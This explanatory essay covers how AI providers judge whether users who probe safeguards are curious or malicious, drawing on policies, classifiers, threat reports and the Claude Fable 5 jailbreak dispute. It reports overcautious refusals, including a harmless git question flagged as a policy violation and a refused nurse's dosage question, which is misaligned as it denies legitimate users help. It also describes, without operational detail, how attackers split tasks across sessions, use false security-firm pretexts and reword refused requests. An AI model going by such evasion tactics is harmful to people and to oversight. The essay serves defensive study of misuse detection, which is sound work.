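# Telling curious boundary probing apart from malicious intent in users of AI systems

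## What a provider sees when a user tests the limits

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft provide AI systems that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks for almost anyone with an account. These providers use safeguards, from the model's training to the filters around it, to stop their systems from helping people do harm, such as building weapons, breaking into other people's computers or abusing children. Some users try to get past the safeguards, usually with a jailbreak, which is an input written to make a model give an answer its safeguards should prevent. Ready-made jailbreaks are easy to find online.

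Boundary probing means testing what an AI system will refuse, without a plan to use the answer for harm. Malicious use means seeking an answer in order to harm someone or break the law with it. The difference is the user's plan, but the provider receives only text and some facts about the account that sent it.

### Four accounts, one message

Four invented users illustrate the difficulty. A 15-year-old finds a jailbreak on a forum and pastes it in for fun. An unaffiliated researcher tests refusals by sending hundreds of slightly reworded requests and noting which ones the model turns down. A hobbyist takes apart the software of a television they own so they can run their own programs on it. A fraudster who wants to get into other people's devices and accounts tells the model they are a security tester.

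Suppose the jailbreak circulating that week includes a sample request asking how to take control of a smart television. The teenager pastes the whole thing without reading it. The researcher submits it as the first item on a long list. The hobbyist has heard that the model refuses such questions and uses the jailbreak to save time, while the fraudster wants to take control of other people's televisions. The provider receives the same text from all four. The request is also realistic, since researchers at Calif had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, take control of a Samsung television.

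The problem remains even without the jailbreak, because the question about the television is a dual-use request, meaning that its answer serves both legitimate and harmful ends. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives an even plainer example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which a programmer might ask before repairing a product and a thief before attacking one. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper on how to train models for such cases, classes a prompt as dual-use when the user's intent is unclear and as malicious when the user states or strongly implies a harmful purpose, so both labels depend on what the user chose to write.

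In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the purpose behind a request. They built 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one task with a benign, an unclear and a malicious purpose, and kept the subject, kind of help and level of detail as constant as they could. Human annotators accepted the intended purpose as valid for every benign and malicious prompt and for about 98% of the unclear ones. People can evidently recognize a purpose when it is written into the prompt, but this is of limited help to a provider because a sensible fraudster would send the benign version. Refusals also need to be treated carefully as evidence. The models' behavior on the unclear prompts often changed when the wording changed slightly but the meaning did not, so two people can ask for the same thing and only one of them have a refusal on record.

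### What the record holds, and what it leaves out

A provider can see more than a single message. According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, the company collects prompts and uploaded files, name and date of birth, payment details and past transactions, IP address, device identifiers, login times and rough location, plus anything a user supplies to establish identity or age. Outside security partners also send it information about fraud and abuse. A provider can use records like these to count how often the model refused a user, check whether the user reworded the request after each refusal, and notice that two accounts share a bank card or a laptop.

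All of this helps, but it can also mislead. A provider that only counted refusals would put the researcher at the top of its list of suspicious users and the fraudster at the bottom. The researcher has hundreds of refusals, many for near-identical requests, and perhaps a second account to keep the tests apart from ordinary work. The teenager has between one and five refusals. The fraudster, if patient, has a clean history of polite professional questions.

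The record doesn't show the user's purpose or who owns the system being tested. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, people may do security research on systems they own or operate, or with the owner's authorization, so the hobbyist's project is allowed and the fraudster's is not. But the provider can't see the hobbyist's receipt. It has only the claim "it's my television", which the fraudster can type too. The provider also can't see whether an answer ends up in a research log, a group chat or an attack on a stranger.

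Even a user's age is uncertain, because a date of birth typed in at sign-up is weak evidence. OpenAI admits users from 13, with a parent's permission until they are 18, whereas an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* describes services not directed at anyone under 18. A teenager may therefore be a legitimate customer of one company and too young for another's service.

Providers can monitor some customers less closely than others. Google keeps prompts and answers from its Gemini programming interface for 55 days to look for violations, according to its *Abuse monitoring* guidelines, but Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* page says business customers can ask to opt out of abuse logging. Microsoft lets approved customers exempt their data from human review, though its *Abuse monitoring* documentation acknowledges that this may make detection less accurate. Many people also reach a model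 through another company's app, and the provider may then see only the app's account. OpenAI's *Safety checks* guide recommends, but does not require, that such companies attach a safety identifier, a stable code for each end user, to requests so that OpenAI can act against one person. Without it, everyone who uses the app can lose access because of one user's behavior.

### From a blocked answer to a police report

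A provider that sees the television request must decide how to classify the user, what to do to the account, and how to hear any objection the user raises.

Providers start with classifiers, automated systems that label a message, conversation or account, for example as a likely policy violation. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of its Claude model that the company has instructed or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several can run at once during a conversation, according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026).

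Microsoft's system combines the labels from individual messages into a score for the customer's whole pattern of use. The score rises with the frequency and severity of harmful content and with signs that the behavior is intentional. A second AI model may then check the result. If that check does not reach the required confidence, or if no automated review is available, an employee may read the material and confirm or correct the label. OpenAI also has trained staff read flagged conversations in context, because automated systems can pick up a warning sign "without fully capturing intent or nuance" (*Our commitment to community safety*, 2026).

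Microsoft gives recurring jailbreak attempts as an example of a sign of intention. This is reasonable, since nobody sends forty jailbreaks by accident, but it shows only that the user meant to get past the safeguards. A researcher also means to get past them, but intends no harm.

The provider's mildest response is a delay, in which the system holds an answer back while it runs further checks. The next is a block, which refuses or interrupts one answer without penalizing the account. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* gives a similar assurance about delays. The message on the screen can suggest otherwise. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, recounts asking Anthropic's coding tool to pick out interesting patterns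 in some new configuration options for git, a standard program for tracking changes to software. The tool replied that the request appeared to violate the Usage Policy. Helton, a security professional, had asked for nothing harmful, and a less experienced user might well have taken the reply as an accusation.

Account-level enforcement goes further than blocking a single answer. It acts against the user through a warning, a limit, a suspension or a ban. OpenAI lists attempts to bypass safeguards among its reasons for sending a warning, and says it may close the account if violations continue. Such a warning is a strike, a recorded violation that counts towards a heavier penalty. Anthropic warns customers who use Claude through its API when violations across the entire account reach certain thresholds, according to its *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

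A limit slows the user down or narrows what they can do. A suspension stops access for a time, and it can come before anyone has established wrongdoing. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company may temporarily withdraw a user's access to a model while it reviews suspicious activity, and it acknowledges that this will occasionally affect legitimate security research. A ban closes the account permanently. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them opening new ones. Google describes closing an account as a last resort for serious violations, but doing so can remove access to other Google services as well as the AI model, which is a heavy loss for someone who uses Google for email.

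A provider's most serious response is a report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material. The television request is far from meeting either standard.

Severe violations can lead straight to a ban, but most violations draw only milder penalties. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* describes a warning or a block as the company's typical response, with bans reserved for "egregious behavior" in very limited circumstances. Bans are still numerous. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page reports that the company closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. That total includes accounts that broke the terms of service or came from countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, so it is not a count of jailbreakers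 or criminals.

A user who thinks a ban was a mistake can usually appeal through a form or a link in the notice and explain what they were doing. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in those six months and reversed 42,000 bans, an overturn rate of about 11%. However, when OpenAI blocks an individual safety identifier over suspicious biology or chemistry requests, it currently cannot unblock it, so a user blocked by mistake could stay locked out under that identifier.

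Providers can also settle part of the question in advance. In a verification program, users prove their identity or profession to get looser safeguards. Anthropic runs one for security work and invites independent researchers to apply as individuals, though only for the "Defense" level of access (*Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*). A safe harbor is a promise not to ban or sue people who test a system in good faith and within stated rules. The researcher would benefit most from one, since Anthropic's policy forbids jailbreaking without prior authorization. A teenager who hasn't heard of these arrangements would get little benefit from either.

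### Two kinds of error

However a provider combines these tools, it will make two kinds of mistakes. Banning the hobbyist is a false positive, because it treats a harmless user as malicious. Accepting the fraudster's story about being a security tester is a false negative, because it treats a malicious user as harmless, and the people harmed may never have used the service. With the same classifier and evidence, reducing one error generally increases the other. A threshold strict enough to catch the fraudster early will also catch more hobbyists.

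The harm from a false positive depends on how severe the provider's response is. Helton's false positive blocked one answer, and rewording the question might have solved the problem. A ban based on the same misjudgment could end the researcher's project and shut them out of tools they need for other work. A provider can therefore defend using a fairly oversensitive classifier to block answers, but it needs much better evidence before it closes an account.

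How often a provider penalizes the wrong person also depends on the base rate (the share of malicious users in the group being screened) and precision (the share of flagged users who are malicious). When the base rate is very low, even an accurate classifier can have poor precision. Organizations that screen their own staff for insider threat, the risk that someone with legitimate access harms the organization, have long been familiar with this problem.

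There are four main views on what providers should do. Some people would penalize deliberate bypassing whatever the motive, because the user knew the rule and set out to defeat it. Others would judge intent from an account's behavior over time. A third group would sort users by who they can prove they are. A fourth thinks most probing needs no penalty, provided the safeguards stop the harmful answer. Much of the disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can at least partly settle: whether anyone can pick out a few attackers among a great many users, whether curiosity turns into harm, whether warnings, limits and bans change users' behavior, how often bans are wrong, and what an appeal needs to be fair.

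## The view that deliberate bypassing should be penalized whatever the motive

Under the strictest of the four views, the user's reasons are irrelevant. Anyone who knowingly tries to defeat a safeguard gets a penalty, including the teenager, the researcher, the hobbyist and the fraudster who sent the television jailbreak.

### The case for ignoring motive

A provider cannot see a user's motive, so a user can easily invent one. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign by what it believed was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organizations and broken into a small number of them. The operators told Claude that it was working for a legitimate cybersecurity firm on defensive testing. Real firms do this work every day, so the operators were posing as the kind of customer Anthropic wants to serve.

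The campaign is good evidence that a plausible stated purpose can be false, but weaker evidence that providers should penalize every bypass. Anthropic did not need a rule about jailbreaks to ban people who were breaking into other organizations' networks, and losing an account is unlikely to deter a state. A rule that ignores motive does have the advantage of speed, because an investigator who finds a deliberate bypass can act without first disproving the user's stated purpose. Speed matters because serious misuse continues. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from fraud and surveillance to biological misuse.

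A rule about conduct is also easier to predict and to apply equally. A speed camera records how fast a car was going, whatever the driver's reason for hurrying, so drivers know in advance what will get them fined and can't avoid the fine with a good excuse. If providers judged motive instead, they would tend to favor people who can describe themselves in professional language. That would help a fraudster with a practiced explanation more than a 15-year-old who might say only "I wanted to see if it worked" when asked about a jailbreak.

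Supporters of the strict view can also point out that a jailbreak is only text, so anyone can copy it. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak had more than 229,000 users when Reddit closed it, and some soon moved to the chat platform Discord. Someone who finds a working jailbreak for fun and posts it there gives it to every reader, including those with worse aims. But this is mainly an argument against publishing jailbreaks. A researcher who reports one privately to the provider does not spread it, and a teenager who pastes in a jailbreak that thousands of people already have adds very little to the danger.

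### What the companies' terms forbid

Anthropic's terms as written come close to the strict view, since their ban on unauthorized jailbreaking makes no exception for curiosity. The ban is also worded more broadly in the policy in force since November 12, 2026 than in the June 2024 policy.

| | June 2024 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden conduct | "Intentionally bypass capabilities or restrictions" | "Intentionally bypass or interfere with capabilities, restrictions, or guardrails" |
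| Place of harmful outputs | The user bypasses the restriction "for the purposes of" getting them | Instructing the model to produce them is one example of a bypass |
| Exception | An "authorized use-case approved by Anthropic" | "Prior authorization from Anthropic" |
| When Anthropic may act | "If we learn that you have violated" the policy | "If we suspect that you may have violated" it |
| Possible penalties | Throttling, suspension, termination | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension, termination |

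The change that matters most for this view is in how the clause treats harmful outputs. Under the 2024 wording, a user who bypassed an overcautious filter to get a harmless answer could argue that the clause did not apply, because they never wanted a harmful output. That argument is much weaker now because the clause largely omits the user's purpose, apart from the word "intentionally". Anthropic might not consider this a substantive change, since its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the latest revisions as clarifications of existing rules.

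The move from "learn" to "suspect" makes the policy less predictable. A rule about conduct is attractive because people who avoid the conduct are safe, but here the company reserves the right to act on suspicion alone. Helton's harmless question about git shows that automated suspicion can be wrong. Anthropic's assurance about blocks at least separates what the filter did from what the user did.

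The 2025 policy, which applied between these two versions, had the shorter list of penalties. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a machine-written summary from a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, records that the 2026 revision added warnings and limits. But Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) had already included warnings, along with changes to a customer's safety settings. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) did not list jailbreaking among that year's main changes. Those changes included a new section on attacks against computers and networks, though the company continued to support the search for vulnerabilities with the owner's consent.

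OpenAI's rule is broader in one respect. Its help page *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* counts attempts, so a user can receive a warning for a jailbreak that failed. Anthropic's clause, read literally, covers people who bypass a guardrail or interfere with one. OpenAI's approach fits the strict view better, because a failed attempt reveals as much about the user as a successful one, and the outcome depends mostly on how good the safeguard was. The page does not mention motive as an excuse, but it lets users explain the context on appeal, so motive can still be considered after the penalty.

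X, the social network that offers the chatbot Grok, added a similar rule to terms that took effect on January 15, 2026. PiunikaWeb reported shortly beforehand that the new text forbids "jailbreaking", "prompt engineering" and "prompt injection" when the user intends them to override safety controls, and that violators can lose their accounts. Prompt engineering usually just means wording a request well, so only the intention to override a control separates a violation from ordinary use.

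### Intention and motive

Defenders of the strict view can reasonably answer the complaint that "intentionally" lets motive back in, because people can act intentionally whatever their motive. Someone who picks a lock does so intentionally, whether they want to steal something or win a bet. Similarly, the provider needs to establish only that the user knew about a safeguard and meant to get past it. This is often easy when the user has copied a long prompt from a jailbreak forum, since such a prompt has few other uses.

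The strict rule is harder to apply when a user is reacting to a mistaken refusal. Suppose a nurse asks what dose of a common painkiller is dangerous, gets a refusal, adds "I'm a nurse" and gets an answer. The nurse knew about the restriction and meant to get past it. So did anyone in Helton's position who reworded a harmless question until the tool answered it. Few people would call either of them a jailbreaker, presumably because the safeguard should not have stopped them. Such exchanges are probably common, since Uppaal and colleagues often found that a small change of wording altered a model's behavior. To separate these users from someone patiently trying to break down the model's safeguards, the provider has to guess what each of them wanted, which the strict rule was meant to make unnecessary.

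The rule also covers tests that few people would want to discourage. A parent might try to talk a chatbot into giving advice about drugs before letting a child use it, and a journalist might check whether a company's safety claims are true. Both intend to bypass the safeguards without using the answer. Supporters can reply that users are poor judges of when a bypass is harmless, so the rule should apply regardless, as a speed limit does on an empty road.

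The comparison with speeding is imperfect, though, because speeding doesn't make the road safer, whereas a person who reports a working jailbreak helps the provider repair the safeguard. Penalizing every bypass gives that person a good reason not to report it.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

A rule against jailbreaking also requires some agreement on what counts as a jailbreak. In June 2026, experts, companies and the US government publicly disagreed about this, with one of the world's most capable AI models at stake.

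Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restricted its use for cybersecurity. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that it was not a real jailbreak. A second dispute had much larger consequences. According to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials that researchers had found a way through Fable 5's guardrails. On June 12 the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer.

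Katie Moussouris's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives the most detailed account of what the researchers did. Moussouris runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The researchers gave the models software containing known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then did further work by hand to produce scripts that tested the fixes. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work and "not a guardrail bypass", and told Matteo Wong of The Atlantic that it was just "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

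Anthropic's own position was slightly different. The company wrote of a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" and added that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Willison quotes the statement in *15 posts tagged “jailbreaking”*. A universal jailbreak would open up a range of forbidden help, and the news site CyberScoop reported that Anthropic's testers had found none in 1,000 hours of trying.

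The government's concern had some basis. The model had refused one request and then helped with a closely related one, and a script that checks a repair may also show an attacker how to exploit unrepaired machines. Moussouris's account also calls for some caution, because Anthropic supplied the paper and Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it, although Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for the opinion. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls, but most had not seen the evidence, so they were backing a judgment about defensive work in general. Moussouris's technical point that a model is less useful to defenders if it cannot help people fix vulnerabilities still seems strong.

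A programmer repairing a product could send the same request as the researchers and get the same answer, even though only the researchers were looking for a way past the guardrails. If the provider counts the request as a jailbreak, it penalizes routine programming. If it exempts the programmer for not intending a bypass, it is judging intention from something other than the text. Providers could remove some of this confusion by publishing a narrower definition, for example by penalizing only prompts with no plausible use except defeating a safeguard. That would protect the programmer, but also a criminal who asked for the same repair.

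Anthropic also objected to the size of the government's response. In its post, quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026), the company argued that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people. A user facing a ban over one harmless bypass could make much the same argument to Anthropic.

### Permission and lighter penalties

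Supporters of the strict view can accept much of this criticism and still keep the rule. They can let people ask permission first, and can keep penalties for minor violations small.

The natural solution for researchers is to get permission. Anthropic runs bug bounties that cover flaws in its classifiers, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*, and people who test within the terms of such a program presumably have the authorization the usage policy requires. Verification programs fit less well, because users who are given looser safeguards do not necessarily have permission to attack the ones that remain. Because permission has to come before the test, it suits a planned study but does not help a person who stumbles on a jailbreak and wants to report it, or a teenager who has never heard of a bug bounty.

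Lighter penalties help more people, because a misjudgment then does less harm. OpenAI describes its warning as a notice that gives the user a chance to change course, and Anthropic's list of penalties now starts with a warning too. However, a provider that uses a range of penalties needs a way to choose among them. It could count violations, which would be predictable but would punish the most thorough tester hardest. Or it could consider what the user was trying to obtain and why, so that motive affects the penalty but not whether the user broke the rule. Courts often treat motive this way in sentencing, and it is a sensible compromise. But it gives up much of the equality and predictability that made the strict view attractive, especially when the company's terms list what it "may" do without explaining when.

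The four example accounts show how the softened rule would work under Anthropic's current terms. The teenager broke the rule by pasting in the jailbreak, and a warning seems about right. The hobbyist broke it too, perhaps without realizing it. Anthropic's exception for security research on a person's own devices applies to the policy's section on computer intrusion, but the ban on jailbreaking is in a separate section on platform abuse. The television project is therefore allowed, but using a jailbreak to speed it up is not.

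The researcher fares worst if nobody has authorized the study. A provider that counted violations would soon suspend or ban the researcher, and the second account could look like a breach of Anthropic's rule against creating multiple accounts to get around guardrails.

Under this policy, a fraudster and a teenager who send the same jailbreak get the same warning. The fraudster then learns to stop using jailbreaks and instead asks polite questions while claiming to be a security tester. Anthropic forbids users to misrepresent professional credentials, which arguably covers this claim, but it can enforce that rule only if it discovers the lie.

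## The view that intent should be judged from an account's pattern of behavior

Some people think a provider should look at what an account does over days or weeks before judging its user's intent. A single message reveals little about intent, but harming someone usually takes several steps, such as choosing a victim, building a tool and repairing it when it fails. An account's history may show those steps even when each message looks harmless. On this view, the provider would still block the television jailbreak, but it would check what else the user had done before deciding on a penalty.

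### What a history can show

The person who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, use the case to argue that providers need to consider a user's questions together, since none of these was a request for help with a bomb. The three questions are more worrying together, but a recreational shooter who liked fireworks might also have asked them. In the paper's tests, attackers who spread a harmful task over many innocent-looking questions kept a considerable advantage over existing defenses, but tracking each user across conversations showed promise.

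In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) propose a detector that records what the model has produced for each user rather than guessing what the user wants, because they think stated intent is too easy to fake. Experts first list the components of a harmful project, which for a password-stealing scam might include a login form, code for sending email and a deceptive message. The detector compares every conversation with the list, adds any new component to the user's total, and flags the user when the total reaches a set share of the list.

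With this design, an attacker can't hide a few harmful conversations among hundreds of harmless ones. But the method never removes a component from the total. A web developer could collect the login form and the email code in an ordinary week, and anyone with wide interests will collect more components the longer they use the service. The method also tracks a single user ID and assumes the attacker doesn't adapt to it, but people running real operations often use many accounts.

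### Three operations that Anthropic shut down

The most detailed public evidence about real accounts is in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Anthropic warns in the introduction that the cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. They therefore show what determined groups do, which may be quite different from what an average fraudster does.

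A group in northern Yemen used Claude Code to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and divided the work among many sessions so that no single session showed the whole project. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all. The group then test-fired a guided rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours its members asked Claude why. These users needed the answers to work, unlike someone who is only testing whether the model will answer.

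In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news for rural audiences. One program sent Claude repeated requests for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions, and another scheduled the finished videos on YouTube. The operator wrote that "no one knows the news is fake". The researcher who sends hundreds of reworded requests may also automate them, but varies the wording to find out which ones the model refuses. The operator in Bangladesh kept using a request that worked and published the results.

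Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude in attacks on companies. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider and posted it on a public website to pressure the company to pay. Curiosity does not explain a ransom demand, but one of these attackers also claimed to have received bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had infiltrated and extorted. A record of legitimate security work is therefore weak evidence that an account is safe.

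In each case the strongest evidence was what the users did with the answers, and it would have been just as strong without a jailbreak. This is a good reason to look beyond the jailbreak. However, Anthropic chose these cases after investigating them, and it does not report how many harmless accounts showed similar early signs.

### What each signal suggests

The range of topics in an account's history is one clue to intent, but it can mislead. Someone who is curious about refusals will probably try many subjects, such as drugs, weapons and hacking, while someone with a harmful plan keeps returning to the same one. People doing serious work also keep returning to the same subject. One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic considered the research dangerous, but it did not claim that the scientists in its biology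 cases intended harm. A wide range of topics can be misleading too. One reseller shared an account among more than a dozen unrelated customers, and the account's mixed history could easily have passed for one person's curiosity.

It also matters whether a user stops after getting past a safeguard or goes on to use the answer. The teenager will probably take a screenshot and leave. The fraudster will have follow-up questions, but so will the hobbyist, because the code may not run on their television the first time. A user who stops may also have everything they need. The Yemeni group, for example, had already built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

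Sometimes probing is preparation for a larger campaign. According to Anthropic, an AI lab that wanted to copy Claude's abilities sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each using a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. The lab then used the techniques that worked on a larger scale. During the test, its activity would have looked a lot like the researcher's.

A named victim is better evidence, since curious people rarely need to name one. The teenager can ask about televisions in general, but the fraudster eventually has to get into a particular person's. Many people have good reasons to name real targets, however, such as security testers working for a client and journalists investigating a politician. An account that names no target may also still be malicious. A Chinese app studio used Claude to talk to at least 25,000 people in two weeks through more than 4,700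 fake dating profiles. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and Anthropic found that no single exchange revealed the deception.

Using an AI system for practical help with a live task seems to distinguish more dangerous attackers from less dangerous ones. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible damage. The user's technical skill and the number of attack techniques were only weakly correlated with the score (0.28 and 0.27). The strongest marker was using Claude to move between machines inside a network the attacker had already entered. The 54 accounts that did this had an average score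 of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

A provider should be careful about using this result to judge intent. Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, so the study can rank malicious users but can't show how they differ from harmless ones. Professional security testers also move between machines in a client's network. Guru and colleagues designed their score to stay high even without clear intent, and give the example of an inexperienced user who accidentally builds a working attack tool while experimenting. The provider has good reason to stop that tool from spreading, but much less reason to ban the user.

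Links between accounts can expose an operation like the one in Bangladesh, but they can also cast suspicion on legitimate work or innocent people. Anthropic connected nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for attack drones, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. Criminals also send requests through stolen access keys, so the activity appears to come from the keys' owners. A provider that banned every account connected with an attack could punish the victim of a theft.

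How a user behaves after a refusal or a ban can also be evidence of intent. When Claude refused some requests from an election-manipulation business targeting Malaysia, the users negotiated milder wording and kept working towards the same goal. After Anthropic banned accounts connected with a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, the platform's operator returned within days. Someone who is only curious has less reason to persist like this. But a person who needs Claude for work and thinks a ban was a mistake might also open a new account, and a nurse might innocently reword a refused question about painkillers, much as the Malaysian operation reworded its requests. Good conduct after a warning also proves little, because a fraudster may have switched to polite questions.

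The signals are more persuasive together. If a user names a company, asks for help with commands inside its network and opens a new account the day after being banned, an innocent explanation is hard to find. A contract with the company would still explain the first two.

### Separating intent from content

A provider that wants to judge an account's history first has to label the conversations in it. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, suggest giving each conversation two independent labels. "Intent" means an attempt to cause or obtain harm, while "content" means that harmful material appears in the conversation. A user who asks for a defamatory message about a coworker shows intent even if the model refuses. Asking for a summary of an online discussion that turns out to contain harassment does not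 show intent. An AI model assigns both labels after reading the whole conversation and a rulebook, which for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, label conversations and not accounts, but each combination has a fairly natural implication for the account.

| Intent | Content | What happened | Implication for the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The user probed and the model refused | Little from one conversation, but worth a review if it keeps happening |
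| No | Yes | Harmful material turned up after an innocent request | No penalty; the provider should find out where the material came from |
| Yes | Yes | A safeguard failed, unless the user supplied the material | Check what the user did next |
| No | No | An ordinary conversation, possibly a safe discussion of a harmful topic | None |

The two labels prevent a provider from blaming users for harmful material that came from a document or from the model's own mistake, but they are less useful for recognizing curiosity. If the television jailbreak works, the teenager and the fraudster each get both labels, because each tried to obtain a harmful answer. Berlin and Swanda suggest that a company might log conversations labeled for intent but not content to investigate repeat abusers, which would again single out the researcher.

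People also disagree about intent, even when they have the rulebook. Berlin and Swanda compared the labels that three people gave to 392 conversations from HarmBench, a standard set of safety tests. For non-violent crime, a broad category that runs from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing, the three disagreed about intent in about 30% of conversations. Three AI models with the same rulebook disagreed in about 8% of the same conversations. For harassment and hate speech, the human raters disagreed in fewer than 5% of conversations.

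Some of the human disagreement came from avoidable mistakes, such as filing a conversation under a neighboring category. The models were more consistent, but they could all be wrong about what the user wanted in the same way. Berlin and Swanda also examined a sample of real ChatGPT conversations on which the models still disagreed. Most were ambiguous, and a human judge could settle them only by deciding beforehand how suspicious to be of the user. The label then partly reflects that decision, so a provider that uses it to decide whether to be suspicious is relying on partly circular reasoning.

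### Training classifiers to state the intent

A classifier may still judge prompts better if it has to consider what the user is trying to do. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,275 prompts chosen because earlier classifiers had been unsure about them. Six university students wrote one sentence about what each user wanted and rated how harmful the request was. Several students labeled some of the same prompts, so 1,724 annotations remained after the researchers removed unusable entries.

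The simplest experiment compared two versions of a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. One was trained to give only a verdict of safe or harmful, and the other to write down the intent first. On two validation sets, the version that wrote down the intent had an F1 score of 0.750, compared with 0.668 for the other. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a classifier catches more harmful prompts and flags fewer harmless ones.

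Ferrao and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Both versions of the model had to state an intent. One was rewarded for a correct verdict in the right format, while the other also had to match the students' description of the intent. The table shows average scores on five outside benchmarks.

| Classifier | Average F1 |
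|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B without further training | 0.749 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained on the students' intents and verdicts | 0.792 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B, the best existing safety classifier tested | 0.809 |
| GPT-5.4 without further training | 0.815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B rewarded for correct verdicts | 0.818 |
| Llama-3.1-8B rewarded for correct verdicts and accurate intents | 0.836 |

Beating GPT-5.4 is impressive for such a small model trained on so few prompts. Rewarding accurate intents produced a more modest gain of 0.018, which varied between benchmarks. The score rose from 0.904 to 0.958 on a benchmark that tests for overreaction to harmless prompts, and from 0.685 to 0.743 on one made from real chatbot conversations, but fell from 0.833 to 0.808 on another. Intent training might therefore especially help people like Helton, whose harmless questions sound dangerous.

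Better verdicts also explain part of the improvement. In an experiment that changed only the annotations, replacing the prompts' original labels with the students' verdicts raised the score from 0.800 to 0.811, and adding the written intents raised it to 0.822. The students agreed only moderately about which prompts were harmful, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

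The students in this study were instructed to infer intent from the prompt alone and not to guess at the user's motivation beyond what the text supported. They would presumably have written the same sentence about intent for all four people who sent the television jailbreak. The training helps a classifier identify the request behind a misleading story, but not the person's reason for making it. Dual-use requests and requests hidden in a deceptive story were also common among the errors that none of the more advanced training methods tested could fix.

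### From labeled prompts to real people

Research on "malicious intent" often examines only single messages. Guo, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection*, built a system at Apple that labels each query in a few milliseconds. They point out that a classifier may flag a request for songs like "I Deserve to Bleed" if it has no information that this is a song title. To address this, their system looks up similar queries with known labels, but it does not use the user's past behavior, which a provider would need to judge an account.

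A classifier that works well on single messages can still misjudge people, partly because errors accumulate. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 200. Someone who has had 10 harmless conversations will probably have no mistaken flags, but someone who has had 400 can expect about two. A provider that simply counted flags would therefore be most likely to misjudge its most frequent users. It could divide the number of flags by the number of conversations instead, but then an attacker could lower their score by adding harmless conversations, such as ones about recipes.

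A long history also requires surveillance. The provider doesn't know in advance whose conversations will matter, so it has to keep and analyze everyone's, including what people write about their health, their marriages and their employers. Anthropic argues that it needs to retain data to identify misuse of its biological capabilities, and the covert platform for virologists did hide its customers' questions by using a service that stored no data. The retention period also matters, because Google's 55 days of Gemini records would miss the beginning of a three-month project.

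One compromise, based on Isak and Dressman's method, is for the provider to keep only a list of the components each user has obtained and delete the conversations. This would be much better for privacy. But a web developer who was wrongly flagged would have no record of the harmless website the login form was for, so the mistake would be harder to correct.

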